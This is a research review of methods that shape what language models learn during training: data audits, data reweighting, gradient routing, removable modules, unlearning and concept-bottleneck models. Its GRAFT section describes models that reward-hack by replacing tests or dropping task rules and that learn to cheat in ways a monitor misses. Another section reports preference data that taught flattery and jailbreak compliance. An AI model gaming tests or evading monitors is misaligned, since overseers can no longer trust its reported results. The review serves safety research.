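*DETER* (2026) describes a way to use the unwanted text instead of just deleting it. The method adds a step to the original training that teaches the model to do worse on medical text. This made medicine harder to relearn even without a filter, but in a small model it did much less damage to general ability when combined with document filtering. Without the filter, ordinary training taught the model the same medicine that the added step was suppressing. Other methods keep the text and confine what the model learns from it to one part of the network.

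### Auditing preference data

Developers can filter training data only if they know what to look for, and in preference training they may not. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search the data for anything unwanted it might teach a model before training on it.

They run each prompt and its two answers through a language model and split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they subtract its strength in the rejected answer from its strength in the chosen one. They then group features whose differences rise and fall together, because a sparse autoencoder often splits one behaviour into many narrow features. They group the features of the prompts too, which lets them look for lessons that apply only to one kind of request. For every pairing of a kind of prompt with a group of answer features, they calculate

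Δ = (average difference on prompts of that kind) − (average difference on the other prompts),

and run a statistical test on the result. Suppose that features for praising the user are on average 0.30 stronger in the chosen answers to physics questions, and 0.05 stronger elsewhere. Then Δ is 0.25. Without the subtraction, many features would look rewarded merely because chosen answers tend to be longer. Finally, a language model reads sample examples and proposes a label, such as "flattery about physics", which a person can check against the data.

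A second version of the audit groups pairs by what the two answers are about, regardless of which one won, and then finds which features the winning answers have more of.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these forecasts by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open preference dataset, and measuring how the features in its answers changed. The version that starts from answers accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). The version that starts from prompts accounted for 58%. It targets rarer patterns, which often involve only about 0.1% of the data.

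The audit found examples in Dolci that rewarded compliance with dangerous requests. As the audit predicted, preference training weakened models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round their safeguards. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters all complied with more harmful requests after this training. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement. Part of the change was therefore a general shift towards compliance.

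The prompt-based version revealed stranger effects. Training on Dolci made the model more likely to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write fan fiction on questionable themes, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links, almost always invented, to its answers on sensitive subjects.

Deleting the responsible data worked best for behaviour that appears in particular tokens. Token filtering brought the rates of bold text, tables, emoji and similar formatting back to near their levels before preference training, with little loss of general ability. But a filter aimed at one kind of formatting often reduced other kinds too. Filters based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective, but removed less of the target. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits that the researchers had implanted, such as cheerfulness.

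The fan fiction was harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues deleted examples of it from the preference data, but the model still became somewhat more inclined to write it. They found many more examples in data from an earlier stage of training, and think that related preference pairs had strengthened a tendency the model already had. Even their best method produced a statistically reliable drop in only one of the four behaviours, the invented links. The audit therefore seems better at finding unwanted lessons than filtering is at preventing them.

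### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the internal structure they want and work out what data would produce it. They write the relation between data and structure as

dμ = χ dh.

Here h lists the weight of each part of the training data, and dh is a small change in those weights. μ lists measurements of the network's internal structure, and dμ is the resulting change in them. One such measurement is the average rise in loss when one component varies around its trained values while everything else stays fixed. χ is a matrix with a row for each measurement and a column for each part of the data. Each entry is the change in one measurement per unit of extra weight on one part of the data.

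To get a desired change in structure, they invert the relation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest reweighting that produces the desired change, if one exists. Suppose we have one measurement and two examples, with χ = (3, 4), and we want to raise the measurement by 1. We could add 1/3 to the weight of the first example or 1/4 to the weight of the second. The pseudoinverse instead gives (0.12, 0.16), which also raises the measurement by 1 because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. The length of this change is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2, which is smaller than 1/3 or 1/4.

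Wang and Murfet can estimate χ without retraining the network for every example. They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained weights and check whether the structural measurement tends to be high when the loss on a given example is high. If so, giving that example more weight in training should lower the measurement, because training would then avoid versions with high loss on that example. Each entry of χ is therefore the negative of the covariance between the measurement and the loss.

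Their first test used a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Some of these heads normally form an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier, the circuit helps predict "cat" after the next "the". One of the main patterns in χ linked this circuit to tokens that repeat an earlier sequence. Wang and Murfet trained new models, multiplying the weight of those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4.

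When the selected tokens had zero weight, the copying heads almost entirely failed to form. Extra weight made the heads form earlier and work more strongly, and models with fourfold weight often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. All the altered models predicted ordinary text worse than the baseline, the zero-weight models worst of all. Someone who already understood the circuit might have chosen the same tokens by hand, so the experiment mainly shows that χ can find the right data.

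In the second test, a network had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, like (()()). The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that only counts will accept them.

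To favour one rule, Wang and Murfet tried to make the other more complex. Their measure of complexity, the *local learning coefficient*, is low when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. In Bayesian learning, the solution with the lower coefficient wins if two have the same loss. They assume that ordinary training behaves similarly. Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula for dh then says to favour nesting by adding weight to each example in proportion to

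χ(counting) − χ(nesting),

where each term is the effect of that example on the complexity of one rule.

Wang and Murfet estimated these effects from networks that had already learned one rule or the other. Correctly nested strings followed by two extra closing brackets should most favour counting. The strings that should favour nesting included ones whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by only two. They then added many strings of one kind or the other to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version.

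With the original data, the networks classified the omitted strings correctly 31% of the time on average. With the data meant to favour counting, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. The data meant to favour nesting raised it to 49.7%. These data were supposed to make counting more complex, but they mostly made nesting simpler. The theory only covers very small changes to the data, and here the added strings made up more than a third of the training set.

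Both rules give the same answer on every string that Wang and Murfet added. The data can therefore influence which concept a network learns even if no label favours one over the other. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the few images of waterbirds on land distinguished the bird from its background. Wang and Murfet's method needed networks that had already learned each rule, but a developer may not have an example of the fault they want to avoid. The reweighting for the induction circuit also took about 500 times as much computing as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect that versions needing less computing are possible. They have not yet shown that controlling structure in this way makes a large model safer.

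### Traits that no single example shows

Wang and Murfet point out that a pattern may be spread over so many examples that filtering them one by one would miss it. The most extreme case is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text, even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), one model, which had a preference for dolphins, paraphrased unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised a second model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. When the text contradicted the preference, the increase was still 18.1 points.

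*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports similar results in eight new tasks, even after a word search and a language model had screened out references to the animals. But the effect is unpredictable. Training on summaries almost always passed on a preference for whales and never passed on one for giraffes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other evidence that the effect is brittle, and work showing that hidden traits can also spread through how developers select data.

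Most of the evidence comes from models trained on data they wrote themselves, and results for pairs of different models are mixed. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so they may need to track where each text came from and test the model that wrote it.

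## Can unwanted learning be confined to one part of the network and removed?

A model still learns from any unwanted text that a data filter misses, and that knowledge may end up in any of its weights. *Gradient routing* keeps text labelled as unwanted in the training data but controls which weights learn from it, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. This can also remove some of what the model learns from unlabelled unwanted text, because a network tends to store that knowledge in the same place as what it learns from the labelled text.

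### Blocking the gradient

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). To remove a subject from a language model, they add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained network, then train it on all the data. When a token belongs to the unwanted subject, they block or weaken its update to the original neurons in those layers, so that most of the learning happens in the extra neurons. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly train the rest of the network on ordinary text to repair the damage.

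To block an update, they replace an activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. The mask m is 1 where the example may teach the network something and 0 where it may not. The two terms always add up to a, so the network's output doesn't change. With m = 0, though, no gradient passes back through the activation, and the weights that produced it learn nothing through it.

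Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted it to do badly on stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When every forest story was labeled, filtering them out held up best after retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than filtering did, even after the team retrained each model on 64 of them. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

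A test on a model with 700 million parameters is harder to interpret. The team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first hurt the model more on ordinary web text than on virology. After the team repaired the model on web text and retrained it briefly on virology, its loss was 0.182 above the original level on virology and 0.032 above it on web text. The comparison is uneven, because the repair used 32 steps of varied web text while the virology retraining repeated two examples. Still, the loss on virology text rose by 0.171 even when the 20 routed tokens were excluded from the measurement, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

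### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this spread from labelled to unlabelled examples *absorption*. They suggest that labelled examples first create useful features in the removable part, and that these features then help the network predict related unlabelled examples. This reduces the errors on those examples, so training is less likely to create the same features in the other weights.

A model with two weights, r and f, shows part of the effect. Its output is r + f, and developers will delete f after training. Both weights start at 0, and the correct output on the unwanted subject is 1. Half the examples of that subject are labelled as unwanted. A labelled example updates only f, while an unlabelled one updates both weights by the same amount. With small steps, f moves twice as far as r, so training ends with f = 2/3 and r = 1/3, and deleting f leaves an output of 1/3. If the developers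 had instead filtered out the labelled examples and trained r alone on the rest, r would have reached 1.

Confining unwanted learning to a removable part of the network only works if that part is active when the network reads unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, a design in which each story passes through one of two separate modules, one for forest stories and one for ordinary stories. Unlabelled forest stories went to the ordinary module, so it learned about forests too. Deleting the forest module then removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

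In another experiment, the team routed a single token, "California", to one number in the activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed.

### Masking weights instead of activations

The early version damaged the rest of the model partly because of where it blocked the gradient. For example, a neuron might have the activation a = w · x, which the next layer multiplies by v. If x = 2, w = 3 and v = 0.5, then a = 6 and the output is 3. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, its slope is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for w and 6 for v. Blocking the gradient at a sets the slope for w to 0, but the unwanted example still changes v. The block also keeps the gradient from reaching any earlier weights that should have received it through a.

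In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use a method they call selective gradient masking. They compute every gradient as usual, then set those for the retained weights, here both w and v, to zero just before the update. The gradient can still pass through the neuron to removable weights in earlier layers. They also switch off the removable part on some text they are confident is harmless, which trains the rest of the network to work without it. On text they are unsure about, they train the whole network normally.

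They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they made one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons removable. They compared the result with a weak filter, which deleted articles classed as biology, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table converts each model's loss into computing power. A figure of 99% means the model predicts that kind of text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computing power.

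| Computing power effectively lost on: | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models used the computing power they saved to train on more text about other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects, but it lost about 5% on general knowledge (the paper also gives 6%). The original method of Cloud and colleagues did much worse here. By the end of training, the model trained with it had got about as far as the weakly filtered model had after a fifth of its training.

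The researchers then retrained the models on biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's level, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model treated with RMU, the method for making a trained model forget, took only 50. Selective gradient masking therefore resisted relearning about as well as filtering. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models of the same general ability, it matched the weakly filtered one.

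The clearest advantage came when some labels were missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Less knowledge leaked into the retained weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

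To look for absorption directly, they measured how strongly each kind of text would update each part of the finished model without masking. Spanish mostly updated the removable part, as expected. But Spanish and English produced updates of nearly the same size in the retained weights, so update size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

### Several removable parts in one model

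*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and several subjects at once. A company may want to give virologists a model with virology knowledge and everyone else a model without it. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version. Roland and colleagues instead trained one model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and switched the modules on or off after training. This took a fifth of the computing power needed to train five filtered models.

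Text on one of these subjects always updates its own module, and in the main experiment it also updated the shared weights half the time. Updating the shared weights helps the model learn the subject but confines the learning less. With every label in place, the results were close to those of filtering on both the retained and the removed subjects, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Small add-on adapters, trained on each subject after the main training, did about as well, but unlike the modules, they interfered with one another when several were active.

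When the team removed half the labels from an 800-million-parameter model's data, the modules did much better than filtering or adapters. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the modular model performed like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the other two methods. It still had a lot of ability in those subjects, though some of that came from general language skill that would remain even with perfect filtering.

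### Routing reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, developers could use a monitor to penalise cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues showed a small version of this problem on a five-by-five grid. They trained a network to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the supervisor could label the square the network had reached in only some episodes. Under ordinary training, the network avoided ghosts in the episodes the supervisor could label and went to nearby ghosts in the others. When they instead routed the labelled episodes to separate modules, one for each kind of square, they could keep only the diamond-seeking module.

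*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, GRAFT, freezes a trained model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Both are active while the model attempts a task. If a monitor flags the attempt as a hack, only the forget adapter learns from it; otherwise, both do. The developers delete the forget adapter before release.

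A flagged attempt keeps its full reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. Ward and colleagues also double the forget adapter's gradient on flagged attempts, because otherwise the model would learn more slowly from flagged hacks than from unflagged ones, which would act like a mild penalty for being flagged.

They also change how each attempt's reward compares with the others. The training algorithm normally subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. Imagine a group with one flagged hack and one honest solution, which each earn 1, and two failures, which earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the three unflagged attempts score 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These add up to −0.5, and the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Ward and colleagues leave flagged attempts out of the average, which becomes 1/3. The unflagged scores are then 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3,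 and they add up to zero. (The algorithm also divides the scores by the spread of rewards in the group.)

The retain adapter must eventually work alone, but the training described so far doesn't prepare it for that. GRAFT therefore also trains the model with the forget adapter switched off, using an *anchor environment*, a similar set of tasks with no opportunity to cheat.

The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into a sum that reached a target, then return both its solution and the program that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number must appear once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected every case of the first kind of cheating and none of the others. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model to cheat 4.7% of the time. They used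 other programming problems as the anchor.

With no intervention, the model replaced the test in most attempts. A reward penalty stopped that entirely, but the model instead learned to remove the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports might have thought this model was honest.

GRAFT reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%. Before the deletion, the same model had cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Ward and colleagues report that honest solutions rose by about 16 percentage points over the starting model, although a table in their appendix shows a rise of 19, from 60.2% to 79.2%. When they trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model solved as many problems but still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing mattered. Training on the anchor environment alone did not teach hacking, but it barely improved performance on the number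 puzzles.

Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour during training, and preventative steering adds that behaviour's direction to the activations. Models trained with either method hacked more and solved fewer problems than models trained with GRAFT. When only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

This experiment does not show that GRAFT can absorb hacks the monitor misses, because those hacks never became common during training. The model could earn its reward by replacing the test, so training put little pressure on it to find another way to cheat. If the easiest hack had been one the monitor missed, the monitor might have flagged few attempts for GRAFT to route.

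A more direct test used a model with 135 million parameters in six small environments. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When flagged answers were penalized, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Across the six environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method compared, including when undetected hacks occurred throughout training, but it often did worse than the penalty on the intended task. In this test, the anchor was the same environment with a penalty for flagged hacks, so some of the model's training did reward it for avoiding the monitor.

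The anchor made no significant difference in the number puzzles. In the small environments, performance without the anchor fell to almost nothing in two cases and below the starting model's in a third.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing long programming tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of those had labels. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, though Ward and colleagues point out that this also means it ignored its user's instruction. The untrained model and one trained only on honest records each cheated about 30% of the time, and a model with both adapters but no routing cheated about 80% of the time. Without that prompt, most of the models cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks honestly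 than the GRAFT model did. Each method had only one training run.

Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for GRAFT's success. The model may not need to look for undetected hacks, the forget adapter may already make those hacks likely and so leave the retain adapter less to learn from them, or the forget adapter may absorb the updates. The first explanation cannot account for the 32B result, because the training records were fixed in advance. They call their evidence for absorption weak because they did not find the clear separation between the adapters' gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

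### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model whose dangerous knowledge is spread across its weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method intended to move that knowledge into a removable part of the model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token.

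Jin and colleagues find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates much more often than general text does. They copy these into new experts and weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. They then delete the new experts and use RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains.

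Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, lowered its score on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, from 83.2% to 62.9%. Guessing would give 25%. Applying RMU after the deletion lowered the score further, to 32.4%. The same RMU step on the original model gave 41.6%, so moving the knowledge first helped, but RMU accounted for much of the drop. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned model raised the score to 80.8%, which is good evidence that they held the knowledge.

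The difference was larger after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

| Score on WMDP-Bio | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deleting the experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the experts in place, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

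Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which applies when the company does all the fine-tuning before it deletes the experts. The row above applies when someone downloads the released model and fine-tunes it. In that case, fine-tuning on harmless instructions undid about 60% of the removal. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text withstood fine-tuning on more tokens than that, even though the tokens came from text about risky biology itself, but those models were smaller and had much less to lose.

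### Making relearning harder

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods such as RMU fail because they change the model's answers without limiting the gradients that later training will produce. The researchers used RMU and other methods to suppress a small model's answers about invented authors, when the model had never seen certain facts about them. They then trained the resulting versions on further facts about the same people. On a measure of how readily a model reproduces such facts, the RMU version's score rose from 0.032 to 0.257, and the score of a version treated with another method, NPO, rose from 0.112 to 0.326.

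Their remedy relies on how a neuron's output changes with its input. A common kind of neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. When z is positive, a small change in z changes the output, so training can adjust the weights. When z is negative, the output stays at 0, so the slope is 0 and no gradient passes back through the neuron to the weights that feed it. Other common kinds of neuron have a slope close to 0 when z is very negative.

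Li and colleagues first train a disposable copy of the model on examples of the unwanted subject and identify the neurons whose input sums rise. They then train the original model to keep those sums far below zero on that subject, while suppressing its answers on the subject and preserving its other abilities. They report that the resulting models resisted later training better than models treated with existing methods.

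In an earlier experiment, they blocked all learning through the 10% of neurons in each layer that had changed most in the disposable copy. The model still learned about three quarters as much as it did without the block. An attacker who has the weights might also be able to find the sealed neurons and reset them, or add new neurons.

### Labels, overlap and timing

Gradient routing tolerates missing labels, but the labelled examples must resemble the unlabelled ones it is supposed to absorb. In Ward and colleagues' small environments, hacking often fell considerably even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could detect. In an addition environment, however, swapping the words the monitor detected with those it missed left the GRAFT model cheating about 60% of the time. A developer would struggle to notice this failure, because the monitor misses the remaining hacks.

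The unwanted ability must also be separable from the useful ones. When REX removed risky biology knowledge, scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by a few points. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of that test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall. In GRAFT, honest attempts also train the forget adapter, so deleting it can remove some of the skill learned from them. In one version of a list-sorting task, the model came to cheat on every prompt. That left no honest attempts to learn from, and a reward penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT.

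Developers who use selective gradient masking or Roland and colleagues' modules must decide what to isolate before the main training begins, so no part of the network will have been set aside for a danger they discover later. GRAFT and REX can start from a trained model, but they need further training and labelled examples of the fault. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation in their models would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a language model into an assistant.

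Confining a subject well also conflicts with teaching it well. In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with an effective loss of 85% of the computing power. A looser version lost only 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. The looser version would suit a company that wants to offer the model both before and after the deletion, but it removes less than filtering does.

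Developers could instead keep the removable part and monitor it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity there could reveal when a model is using a dangerous ability. Such a monitor would miss anything the rest of the network had learned.

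## Can a network be built so that its concepts are known in advance?

Removable modules give a few subjects a known place in the network, but training still determines which concepts form inside each module. In a *concept bottleneck*, developers choose a list of concepts in advance, train one unit of the network to represent each, and make the network compute its answer from those units. They should then be able to read a concept from its unit and change the concept's effect on the answer by changing that unit.

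Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers. Imagine one that sorts birds. It first scores "webbed feet" and "hooked beak" from 0 to 1, then computes

waterbird score = 3 × webbed feet − 2 × hooked beak.

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3, so the result comes mainly from the feet. Someone who can see that the feet are not webbed can set that unit to 0, and the total drops to −0.4. Training requires labels for both concepts as well as for the final answer. But because the background has no unit, the network should be unable to sort birds by whether they are over water.

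### A language model with named units

A language model built from named concepts needs concepts for nearly everything people write about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

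A language model tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases, producing about 14 million different tags. To turn these into the list of concepts, the team grouped similar tags, threw out incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A smaller classifier then marked which concepts appeared in each of about 11 billion passages of training text.

The labels apply to whole passages, but the model scores concepts at each token. If k_t is a concept's score at token t, training compares the label with

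1 − Π_t (1 − k_t),

the chance that the concept appears at least once. Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The model can therefore satisfy the label by finding the concept anywhere in the passage.

The named units sit between the last layer and the output. There, the model splits its activation h into three parts,

h = k̂ + û + ε.

k̂ is the sum of the named concepts' learned directions, each weighted by how active the concept is. û is the same kind of sum for 101,196 other units that have no names when training starts. ε is the residual, what remains after k̂ and û. The next step only multiplies and adds, so each concept's contribution to the score of each possible output token can be calculated exactly. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed units contribute at a time.

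The explanation is exact only for this last step. It can show that "medicine" raised the score of "dose", but the 32 layers that computed how active "medicine" should be are as hard to interpret as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the entire model is understandable.

### Performance

The table gives scores for Steerling-8B and other open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025. The first column is the average score on seven tests before the models were trained to follow instructions, and the second is the average on six tests afterwards.

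| | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the results in the first column as within about 10% of the other models' on average, and point out that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The results in the second column compare less favorably. It is hard to tell from either column how much the named units reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data and training.

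Pairs of models that differ only in the concept module are better evidence. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, compared such pairs at three sizes and found nearly the same accuracy, with a small penalty that stayed about constant across sizes. Madsen and colleagues trained more pairs over a thousandfold range of computing power and also found that the penalty did not grow. All these pairs were smaller than Steerling-8B, and both studies come from Guide Labs.

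### How much of the output the named units explain

Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute contributions of the named units, the unnamed units and the residual to each output score, then calculate the share that comes from the named and unnamed units together. This share averaged 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after.

This figure pools the named and unnamed units. If the residual contributes 1, the share is 8/9, or 89%, whether the named units contribute 1 and the unnamed ones 7 or the reverse. So the figure does not show how much of the output depends on concepts chosen in advance. The unnamed units learn to reconstruct whatever the named ones miss, and someone must work out afterwards what they mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding units for British spelling, typing errors and broken text encoding. Identifying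 such units is useful, but it is the same kind of work as labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The residual, ε, lets information bypass the bottleneck. Because ε is defined as whatever is left over, the three parts always add up to h, so the output can use everything it could have used without a bottleneck. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual. When Madsen and colleagues left the residual out of a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They kept the residual and discouraged the model from relying on it by randomly dropping some of it during training.

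Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. The two results are compatible, because a model trained with a residual may depend on it less once training ends. But a small effect on multiple-choice tests would not rule out a rare and important behaviour that depends on the residual.

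### Leakage

A named unit can also carry information that its name does not mention, which is called *leakage*. Suppose the bird classifier scores webbed feet at 0.95 when the bird is over water and 0.85 when it is over land. Both scores correctly indicate webbed feet, but the next layer can use the difference to detect the background. Training encourages this whenever the extra information lowers the loss. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a unit called "sports" also encodes gender. The unit's calculated contribution to the output would still be correct, but someone who read "sports" would not know that gender had affected it.

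One defence is to feed the true labels into the next step during training instead of the model's own concept scores, because a label of 1 or 0 can't also carry a hint about the background. Koh and colleagues used the true labels throughout training. Nobody labels Steerling-8B's text when it is in use, so the model must eventually work from its own scores. Its developers therefore began with the true labels and gradually reduced their use.

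In the smaller models, they tested the effect of removing the labels too early. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each unit favours match the unit's name. The rating rose to about 3.7 when true labels were still used half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when their use fell to zero. The models performed the same on ordinary tests in both cases, so a developer who checked only ability would not have noticed that the units had drifted from their names. Steerling-8B dropped the labels only late in training, and its final rating was 3.81.

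Steerling-8B detects its named concepts in new text with an AUROC of 0.962, although the labels it has to match came from the automatic classifier. Ismail and colleagues fitted probes for the named concepts to the concept units and to the rest of the representation, and the probes on the concept units did better at every size. The independence loss, which rises when the named and unnamed parts vary together across tokens, increased from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction training. With this overlap, a developer who switches off a named unit may leave a copy of the concept elsewhere.

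None of these would reliably catch the "sports" unit that encodes gender. To catch it, one would take passages with the same "sports" label and test whether a probe can predict gender from the unit's strength. With 33,732 units, one would also have to guess which hidden information to look for in each.

### Editing the units

If the units work as intended, a developer should be able to correct the model by changing them. After its main training, Steerling-8B often could not be corrected this way. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the model's activations and checked whether the concept appeared in the text it generated. Among the less common concepts, roughly a third never became active, however strongly the team applied the direction. The main training had not included such edits, so the team added short training phases that taught the model to respond to them.

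Afterwards, edited text scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2, with a combined score of 1.15. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

An outside group had less success with a practical task. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases and asked it to identify those that needed urgent attention. It identified 51 of the 144 that did. They then changed the 20 named concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. On the cases written by physicians, their best setting corrected 17 of 85 misses but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts instead corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant.

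Steerling-8B was at a disadvantage here because the public version at the time had not been trained to follow instructions, and only 8% of the concepts in its general vocabulary are medical. Still, Basu and colleagues got better results with an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They took the difference between its mean activations for hazards it had caught and for hazards it had missed, and added that direction to its activations. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong, though they tested the direction on the same cases they had used to find it.

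Guide Labs' own demonstrations mostly concern what the model writes. In one, the model described a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. Guide Labs concluded that this allowed more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But the edit changed a description, and only a test of hiring decisions, like the one Karvonen and Marks ran on other models, could show whether the model still relied on gender in making them.

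### Forcing most weights to zero

OpenAI has tried to make the whole computation readable, not only the last step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections per neuron, the network cannot easily spread a concept over many places or use one neuron for many unrelated computations.

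The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks. For each, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of components that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

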